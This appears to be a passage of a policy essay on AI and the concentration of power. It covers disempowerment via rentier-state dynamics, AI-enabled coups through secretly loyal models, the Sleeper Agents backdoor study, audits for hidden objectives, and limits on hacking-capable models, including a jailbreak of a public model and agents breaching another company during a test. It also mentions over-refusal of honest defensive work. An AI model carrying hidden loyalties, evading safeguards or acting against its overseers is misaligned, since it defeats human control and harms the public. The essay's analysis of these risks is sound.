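Their main evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil. Rulers in many of these states have neglected the public. But Oman and Equatorial Guinea treated their people very differently, though both received a little over $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to nine in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

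The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think such differences depend on how threatened the rulers feel, because rulers who fear a revolt build welfare states. This suggests that people can keep some leverage even when the state doesn't need their work. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can later withdraw the welfare, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones would make rulers much less afraid of revolts.

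Norway is a more hopeful case. Its oil fund holds over $300,000 per citizen, but it was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. The resource curse is also disputed. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to produce dictatorship, though other researchers find that there has been one since the 1970s. Existing democracies may therefore be in a better position than the comparison with Equatorial Guinea suggests.

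*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if nobody set out to take it. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't run without human labour and judgement. Police and soldiers limit how badly a government can treat the public, because they come from the same families as the people they police and can individually refuse orders. Automated forces would remove both restraints. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, they might become too complicated for anyone to use without AI.

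Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on healthy institutions to correct failing ones only moves the problem from one institution to another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would no longer fund the state, and the state would gain economic power over them.

A better objection is that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Retired people in rich democracies mostly do no paid work and would be little use in an army, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote. But elections depend on officials who count honestly and soldiers who accept the result, and AI could replace those officials and soldiers too.

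*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they combine uninterrupted progress in AI with gradual human disempowerment. Rapid progress is now easier to believe than disempowerment. No state has ever done without its people's cooperation, so the argument for disempowerment relies on analogies with oil states and earlier technologies.

### Coups that need few people

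Power could also change hands quickly. A coup normally needs some people to take part and many more to stand aside. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe how advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, carry one out:

- A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only its leader.
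- Someone at an AI company could train models to be secretly loyal to them. Military robots running these models might pass every test and then seize the capital.
- A few people in a company or government could keep for themselves AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until they could take over.

Some evidence suggests that a secret loyalty could survive testing. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A date is a much simpler trigger than a plan to overthrow a government, but the same weakness in testing would help a plotter.

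Armies still consist mostly of people, but Davidson and his co-authors argue that partial automation might be enough for a coup, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. A plotter would also have to trust AI with overwhelming force, and nobody would be left to restrain it if it turned out to have aims of its own. That risk might deter a careful plotter but not a reckless one.

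Rival AI companies might expose or resist a plot if their models were nearly as good. Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, doubts they would stay that close. The leading companies have been within a few months of each other, but if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same few months would mean a much larger gap in capability. If research moved ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at today's pace. The police and army might then depend on a single company, and people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

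Keeping several companies at similar levels of capability would reduce this danger, but Cotra notes that this is hard to arrange. She also shares Bostrom's worry that close competition leaves less time for safety.

### What a personal AI would restore

If everyone had AI as capable as the government's, they would be better informed and could organise more easily, but the government still wouldn't need them. Soldiers can stop a massacre by refusing to fire, because the general has nobody else to do the shooting. Giving dismissed soldiers an excellent AI doesn't restore that power, because the general no longer depends on them.

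The same is true of taxes. If households provide 80% of a government's revenue and half of them refuse to pay, the government loses 40% of its income. If taxes on AI companies have cut the households' share to 10%, the same protest costs the government 5% of its income, even if the protesters' AI organises the refusal perfectly.

This is a reason to watch where governments get their revenue. Drago and Laine note that in 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They would see a shift towards similar dependence on AI companies as a sign that people were losing leverage.

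One proposed remedy is for people to own AI that earns money. Each person would have agents trained on their own knowledge and judgement, and the state would tax the income those agents earn. If people refused to cooperate, the state would again lose tax revenue. This would directly address people's loss of leverage over the state, unlike an AI that only defends its owner.

It would succeed only if the agents could find paid work. A bookkeeper's agent may know her clients' habits, but a large company could offer those clients ten thousand copies of a better model. Drago and Laine accept that human skills won't stay competitive forever. They hope that if tools make workers more productive for a few years instead of replacing them, many people will have time to acquire a share of the AI economy. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

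Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that could represent people's interests in decisions too fast or complex for them to follow. A delegate might read every planning application in a city and object to those that would harm its user. This helps as long as the city has to consider objections, so the delegate's influence comes from a law that someone else enforces. Personal AI could also help people organise strikes and mass protests, which were the most effective check on governments in the past. But these work only against rulers who still need people's cooperation.

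### The gap in computing power

Open-weight models give people AI nearly as capable as what governments and AI companies have, but not the computing power to run as much of it. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, found that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models about as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier, at least on standard tests.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, an Anthropic and Amazon site, first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. If a powerful home computer draws 500 watts, New Carlisle's hardware can draw as much power as 2.07 million of them. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so the equivalent number of home computers could easily be between 1.5 and 2.9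 million.

The gap in money is even wider. SpaceX's Colossus 2, which ranks second by power at 946 megawatts, cost about $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). That would buy about 14 million gaming graphics cards at $2,500 each.

The gap is also growing. Epoch AI found that the record computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If this continued for four years, someone who kept the same computer would fall behind by a further factor of about 116.

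People can pool their computers. In 2020 more than a million volunteers lent computers to Folding@home, which simulated the proteins of the new coronavirus. Together these computers had more computing power than any supercomputer of the time. This worked because each computer could do part of the job separately. Many AI agents could divide up work in the same way, for example by each reading different government records.

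Training a new model is harder to spread out, because the computers have to keep exchanging results. An update to a model with ten billion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, is 20 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, and 0.4 seconds over a data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second. Researchers have found ways to exchange updates less often. Drago and Laine hope that companies such as Prime Intellect, which trains models on scattered computers, will let independent groups build their own models.

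Even for work that divides easily, matching New Carlisle would take a large organisation. If people lent their computers for eight hours a day, it would need 6.2 million computers. Somebody would have to recruit the owners, choose the tasks, check the results for sabotage and keep government agents from taking over.

Existing organisations could more easily rent computing power. Suppose a union's million members each pay $5 a month for AI. If an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs $2.50 an hour to rent, the union can run about 2,700 of them all year. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, so the union would have about one four-hundredth as much computing power. But checking a ministry's contracts for corruption takes less AI than running the ministry.

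### Whom the assistant serves

Most people use AI that runs on a company's computers. The company can change it, read what people tell it or withdraw it, and all of these have happened:

- In February 2025 users found that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had instructions to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the instructions.
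- In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case.
- In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. It gave the model back to paying users after they complained.

None of these changes was an attempt to oppress anyone. But a government could demand similar changes in secret, much as Britain secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to help investigators. Someone planning a lawsuit or a protest may tell an assistant far more than they would put in an email, so access to the assistant would be very useful for surveillance. A government could use an assistant this way even if it were as capable as the government's own.

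Companies also have good reasons to limit what their assistants do. Altman writes that OpenAI will err on the side of caution when it is uncertain about a danger, and relax the limits as it learns more. This is sensible when the danger is a pathogen, but it leaves the company to decide what its users' AI may do for them.

A downloaded model keeps working whatever its maker later decides, but it can still carry its maker's loyalties. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight Chinese model released in January 2025, avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre or gave the official line. The American company Perplexity retrained a copy to answer them. Users could correct this bias because it was easy to notice, but a well-hidden loyalty might go unnoticed for years.

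Confidential computing is a compromise between using a hosted model and running one at home. Special chips keep data encrypted in memory and produce a signed statement identifying the program that is running, so a user can rent a computer without letting its owner see the conversation. Drago and Laine recommend it while powerful chips are too expensive for most homes. But in 2025 researchers extracted secret keys from several such systems with equipment costing under $1,000. The attacks required physical access to the machine, which a host has.

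| | Hosted frontier model | Open-weight model on rented computers | Open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The best available to the public | Some months behind | Often further behind, since the model must fit on one machine |
| Computing power | As much as the user can pay for | As much as the user can pay for | One machine |
| Who can read the conversations | The host, and any authority that can compel it | The host, unless confidential computing works | Anyone who breaks into or seizes the machine |
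| Who can change the model | The host | Mainly the user | The user |
| Who can cut off access | The host or its government | The host, though the user can move the model elsewhere | Someone who takes the machine or its power supply |
| Could training have left a hidden loyalty? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most people would do best to use a hosted model for ordinary work and a weaker one at home for anything they want to keep from the host or the government. The home model could also check the hosted one's advice, since experiments with AI wardens suggest that a weaker model can often spot manipulation by a stronger one.

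### Courts, auditors and newspapers

Some institutions have powers that no AI assistant can give its user. A court can order a ministry to hand over documents, and a legislature can cut off the ministry's funding.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists documents about its bulk collection of Americans' phone records. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise the programme, and Congress ended it that year. Nobody involved matched the agency's computing power. But exposing the programme took an insider willing to leak, and an agency staffed by AI might have none. Outside inspectors would then need another source of evidence, for example a searchable record, which officials can't alter, of every instruction given to the agency's AI.

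Inspectors would need strong AI of their own to use those records. Reading ten million pages at two minutes each would take one person about 167 working years, but many copies of a model could do it in days. Drago and Laine also propose AI auditors that could examine secret files and report only whether the rules had been followed. Governments and companies might accept these more readily than human auditors, who could leak the files.

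Auditors also need access to the AI they are checking. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, four teams looked for a hidden objective that the researchers had trained into a model. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Members of the public can normally only talk to a model too, and an equally capable assistant wouldn't give them the access the other three teams had. A law could give that access to independent auditors.

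In a Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally, with a third party checking that they comply. This would stop a company from keeping a much better model to itself. Newspapers, courts and rival companies could then use the same models as the developer, though not with the same amount of computing power. But criminals could buy the models too. Selling to vetted oversight bodies first would keep much of the benefit at less risk.

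Governments can also ignore or dismantle institutions. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse in government departments. A judge ruled in September that he had broken the law, but didn't give them their jobs back. Better AI would not have helped them. Oversight bodies need secure funding, leaders whom the government can't easily fire, and AI from a supplier that doesn't take the government's orders.

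### Orders that AI should refuse

A court's ruling has little effect if the government's machines obey only the government. Rules about what military and police AI may do could restore the check that human soldiers provide when they refuse illegal orders. German law, for example, forbids soldiers to obey an order to commit a crime. Planned Obsolescence suggests training models to put the law above the orders of the company that made them, with controls to stop the company's chief executive from secretly retraining them.

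Requiring military AI to obey the law isn't enough if a ruler can rewrite the law. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, and a law-abiding AI would have carried out much of what that government did next. Military AI should therefore refuse some orders whatever the law says, such as an order to stop a legislature from meeting.

An AI may also find it hard to judge in a few minutes whether an emergency is real, especially if the plotters supply its information. A simpler rule would prevent armed machines from operating inside the country unless two branches of government each gave approval with their own digital key. Whoever wrote such rules would gain power too, so the rules should be public and outsiders should test whether the machines follow them.

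Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This can backfire if a small force is enough for a coup. If each supplier has a 5% chance of having built in a secret loyalty, using more suppliers raises the chance that at least one has done so.

| Arrangement | Chance that plotters can act |
|---|---|
| One supplier controls all the machines | 5% |
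| Three suppliers control a third each, and a third is enough for a coup | 14% |
| Three suppliers, and any operation in the capital needs approval from two suppliers' systems | 0.7% |

Splitting the contract makes a coup more likely unless the suppliers' systems also have to check one another. The last figure assumes the systems' faults are independent, which may be optimistic. Cotra warns that AI systems trained in similar ways could all be unreliable and might even cooperate against the governments they serve.

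If these rules worked, they would protect everybody, including people with no AI. A private person could use AI to help campaign for the rules, but not to force an army to follow them.

### The case for some concentration

Some people think that spreading power widely would be more dangerous than concentrating it. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues for leaving the most dangerous capabilities to a central authority. Making society more resilient probably couldn't replace such control, it argues, because attackers can target whatever defenders have neglected or release two pandemics at once. It also argues that most people could still live well under the authority, because AI would create so much wealth that supporting everyone would take only a tiny share of it.

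A reader replies that great inequalities of wealth become inequalities of power through lobbying and media ownership, so people would stay comfortable only as long as the powerful allowed it. The reader also doubts that a small group could ever defeat the strongest states, since pathogens spread slowly and drones can fight other drones. But an attack could kill millions of people without defeating the state they live in.

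Drago and Laine also warn that if a single authority controlled advanced AI and became corrupt, or a corrupt successor took over, nobody could correct it. They point to the Soviet Union, where the temporary dictatorship of Marxist theory was supposed to give way to a stateless society, but the state grew stronger and Stalin inherited its powers. Drago and Laine would rather make catastrophes less likely, for example by screening DNA orders and disinfecting indoor air. They expect a major AI attack to lead to demands for the centralisation they fear.

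The essay is right that some capabilities are too dangerous for everyone to have, and the slowness of biological defence is a good example of why. But restricting a capability doesn't require giving one authority unchecked power. A few licensed laboratories could have AI that designs pathogens for vaccine research, while courts, legislators and independent inspectors supervised them. None of those laboratories would need to control an army or the news. This separation is harder to maintain if one general-purpose model can do all these jobs, because the separation then depends on the model's safeguards and on supervisors whom its owner can't dismiss.

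## Limiting or delaying access to capable AI

The alternative to giving ordinary people comparably capable AI is to limit access to it, but before 2026 there was little evidence of how well this works. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse, but the model proved fairly harmless. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access to models that were good at hacking.

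| Form of limitation | How it protects people | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a model | Outsiders can't use it | Someone steals the model, or a rival builds an equally good one |
| Giving it first to vetted defenders | They fix flaws before attackers find them | They find more flaws than anyone can fix, or the vetting excludes people who need help |
| Blocking dangerous requests | The public gets most of the model's abilities and few of the dangerous ones | Some users trick it, and it refuses honest work |
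| Keeping weights closed | The developer can monitor users, ban them and correct the model later | Open-weight models catch up |

Blocking requests works only while the developer keeps a model's weights (the files that make it up) private, because users who have the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

Withholding a model also doesn't prevent accidents inside the company that made it. Earlier in 2026, during a hacking test that OpenAI ran with its AI agents' usual safeguards off, the agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then paused some training for two weeks to improve its isolation and monitoring.

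### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that could use it to secure important software. Anthropic named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. It expected other developers to have similar models soon, perhaps without safeguards, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

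Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. At a partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account. Neither Firefox users nor the bank's customer needed access to the model.

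Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repaired their own code faster. Customers of Claude Security, a product that uses a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

The backlog has since grown. A public tally by Anthropic (2026) shows 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects by 2 November, and 629 of those flaws (12%) had known patches. The true share of flaws patched may be higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and some reports may be false alarms.

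Garfinkel and Dafoe's flaw-finding model suggests that such a backlog can remove most of the benefit of a head start. If each side finds half of 100 flaws and the defenders fix all they find, the attackers are left with 25. If the defenders fix only an eighth of what they find, the attackers are left with about 47, close to the 50 they would have had if the defenders had no head start.

The first partners were mostly large technology companies, and few came from power, water or healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in those sectors. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The first and new partners together, about 200, were at most 0.1% of that number. A school or small clinic had little chance of joining,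 though it could benefit from patches to the software it used.

### How far ahead the model was

Restricting a model does little good if the public can already get an equally dangerous one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measured exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

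The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

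If Epoch AI is right, the restriction probably hindered attackers more than defenders, because an attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender can often repair a flaw without one. It still hindered defenders somewhat, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves maintainers from checking false alarms.

### A public version that refuses

On 9 June, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that it was in the same class as Mythos Preview but had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological requests. A small group of vetted users got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

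According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, monitor each conversation and block requests that could help an attack. Anthropic deliberately set them to block some probably harmless requests too, so someone who tricks the classifiers may gain access only to a harmless task.

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July.

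The technique had revealed very little, since Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still added a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. Users lost access for 19 days over a borderline case, and the model they got back was more restrictive.

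Blocking also has to withstand repeated attempts. When OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into helping with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and a more than 99% chance with Sol. In practice, OpenAI also has classifiers that can stop a request the model would accept, and it makes the model more cautious with accounts that look risky.

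### Programmes for trusted users

OpenAI gave vetted defenders wider access than Anthropic did. Neowin reported that OpenAI opened GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for security work, to thousands of developers while Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview to a few companies.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what each level of access allowed in May. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a flaw that was already public. The version for verified defenders wrote one but wouldn't try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only a small group could use, also prepared an attack on the live site.

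By August the programme was called Daybreak and had two levels: Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for people who test attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version carried out advanced hacking requests in the company's own test.

| Model and level of access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general public | 1.5% |
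| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

GPT-5.6-Cyber is a further-trained version of Sol. The test measured whether models would do the tasks more than how well they could do them. Daybreak Blue is more useful than its 2% result suggests because it removes many of the blocks on finding flaws and checking patches.

Both individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use and requires individual members to log in with a hardware security key. But vetting is imperfect, and a larger programme gives attackers more accounts to steal. If each account had a 0.1% chance of being misused in a year, 200 accounts would produce one case every five years on average, while 10,000 would produce ten a year.

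OpenAI was stricter with Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for hacking ability. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, then gave a small group of testers access to its full hacking capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI wouldn't name the organisations. OpenAI launched Astra with safeguards on 3 September and said paying customers would get access within days.

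### How long limits last

Limits on a closed model lose much of their effect once anyone can download a comparable one. Estimates of how long that takes depend on what researchers measure.

| What trails the closed frontier | Estimated delay | When estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average | May 2026 |
| Best open-weight models, hacking (AISI) | 4–7 months | August 2026 |
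| Best open-weight model, hacking (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Models that run on one gaming graphics card | 6–12 months | 2025 |

The second row comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The leading model in the third row is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Its score is roughly what the best closed models had reached by early spring, around when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. So the head start that began in April may be nearly over, although a benchmark score can't show whether GLM-5.3 would work as well in a real attack.

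Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open-weight models had fallen slightly further behind the leading models in general ability since October 2025. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, warns that an average over many tests can hide a large difference on one of them. A model four months behind in general may be further behind at the task an attacker cares about.

The delay for home computers may be longer than the table suggests, because developers are more likely to tune small models to do well on tests. But home models have improved quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* describes an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. The model uses only 5.1 billion of them for each piece of text it writes, which makes it fast enough to run on an expensive laptop.

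Falling prices also weaken limits by letting an attacker run more copies of whatever model they have. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about 13-fold a year. Finding the attack on HAWK cost about $100,000. At that rate of decline, the same work would cost about $7,700 a year later and $590 after two years. Defenders benefit from the same price cuts only if they can also afford the repairs.

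### Using the delay

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, that society should treat such delays as "adaptation buffers". An adaptation buffer is the time between a capability first appearing in a frontier model and becoming widely available. Toner thought that keeping a capability scarce permanently would require ever more intrusive controls as it became cheaper. She proposed using the buffer to prepare for when anyone could have it.

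On this view, the value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders can use it. Suppose it takes a month to check a newly found software flaw, two weeks to write a patch, and another 55 days for organisations to install half of the patches they need. The total is about 100 days, which fits within a six-month buffer. The world's fastest vaccine for a new disease took 326 days to authorise, which is longer than the buffer. For biology, a six-month buffer would help mainly with measures such as buying masks and installing air filters, and the case for restricting the capability for much longer is stronger.

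A buffer that depends on how fast competitors work is also hard to plan around. One proposal is a fixed disclosure period, in which a developer that intends to publish a model's weights must first announce what the model can do and let defenders use it. This resembles a custom in software security, where researchers who find a flaw usually keep it private for 90 days while the software's maker writes a patch.

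A fixed period would give defenders a date to work towards, and the developer wouldn't need anyone's approval once it ended. If open-weight models trail the frontier by six months, a 90-day period would extend the gap to about nine months. But a rule in one country wouldn't bind developers elsewhere, and people could download a foreign model. Ninety days is also too short to clear a backlog of flaws like the one in open-source software. Paying maintainers to fix them might do as much good as lengthening the period.

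### Open weights since 2024

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, argued that critics of open weights needed to show marginal risk, not just that someone could misuse an open model. Marginal risk is the extra harm that open release would cause beyond what criminals could already do with search engines, other software and closed models, after taking defences into account. The paper found that existing research was too weak to measure it for most kinds of misuse. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration likewise found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

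Those were reasonable conclusions about the models of 2024. Since then, models have become able to break into well-defended networks, and criminals have begun to use open-weight models in attacks. Marginal risk is still the right way to judge any one release. In the Fable 5 episode, for example, the government reacted to something that weaker models could already do.

However, judging each release by its marginal risk can miss a gradual build-up. If every new open-weight model makes attackers 10% more dangerous than the last one, no single release looks alarming, but ten releases make attackers about 2.6 times as dangerous. Developers also can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

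The case for open weights became stronger in one respect in June, when Anthropic cut off Fable 5 while people running downloaded models could keep using them. A hospital that relies on AI to watch for intruders has good reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup, even if a closed one is better.

None of the benefits of open weights depends on new open models matching the frontier when they are released. It makes sense to delay releasing the weights of a model that is far more capable than anything people can already download, especially if it could help someone make a pathogen, but there is little point in delaying one that is no more dangerous than its predecessors.

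### Objections to limits

Limits can leave defenders without the tools they need. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many security workers were getting frequent refusals from frontier models. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards on Astra would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Programmes like Daybreak work well for a security company but not for a school that has no security staff to apply or to use the model, unless the company that manages the school's network has access.

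Supporters of wide access also object that serious attackers will get powerful AI anyway, as Howard argued in 2023. This is probably true of the major governments, but it is less true of ordinary criminals, who in autumn 2026 were mostly using cheap open-weight models and illegally resold access to commercial ones. The resale shows that people can get around limits. But if criminals could easily have used the strongest models without safeguards, they would have had little reason to rely on cheap ones. Even a limit that some people evade can reduce the number able to carry out the worst attacks.

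Early access favours companies that are already powerful. Glasswing's first partners included Amazon and Google, which are also investors in Anthropic. A large software maker gains a commercial advantage if it secures its products months before a smaller rival does. Starting with large companies made sense because a flaw in Apple's or Microsoft's software can affect hundreds of millions of people, but that reason also applies to small projects that much of the internet depends on. AI developers could make access fairer by choosing partners according to how many people depend on their software, and by publishing the criteria.

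The most serious objection is that limits require people to trust whoever sets them. A developer that calls its own model too dangerous to release may be right, but the claim also promotes the model, so outside reviews like Epoch AI's are valuable. Governments can also misjudge, or put their own citizens first. When the US government began restoring access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, it started with American organisations, while foreign Glasswing partners had to wait.

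On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the US government's request. Fortune (2026) reported that the company objected to making this process the "long-term default". The public got the model about two weeks later, after more testing and meetings with officials. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the government and AI companies as negotiating access "case-by-case, in real time".

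Negotiations of this kind give officials wide discretion, which a government could use to reward friendly companies or keep the best AI from its critics. Anthropic has called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Such rules could specify in advance which test results justify a restriction, make each restriction expire unless officials renew it with fresh evidence, and let those refused access appeal to someone independent of both the company and the government. An expiry date would be especially useful because a restriction has little purpose once people can download an equally capable model.
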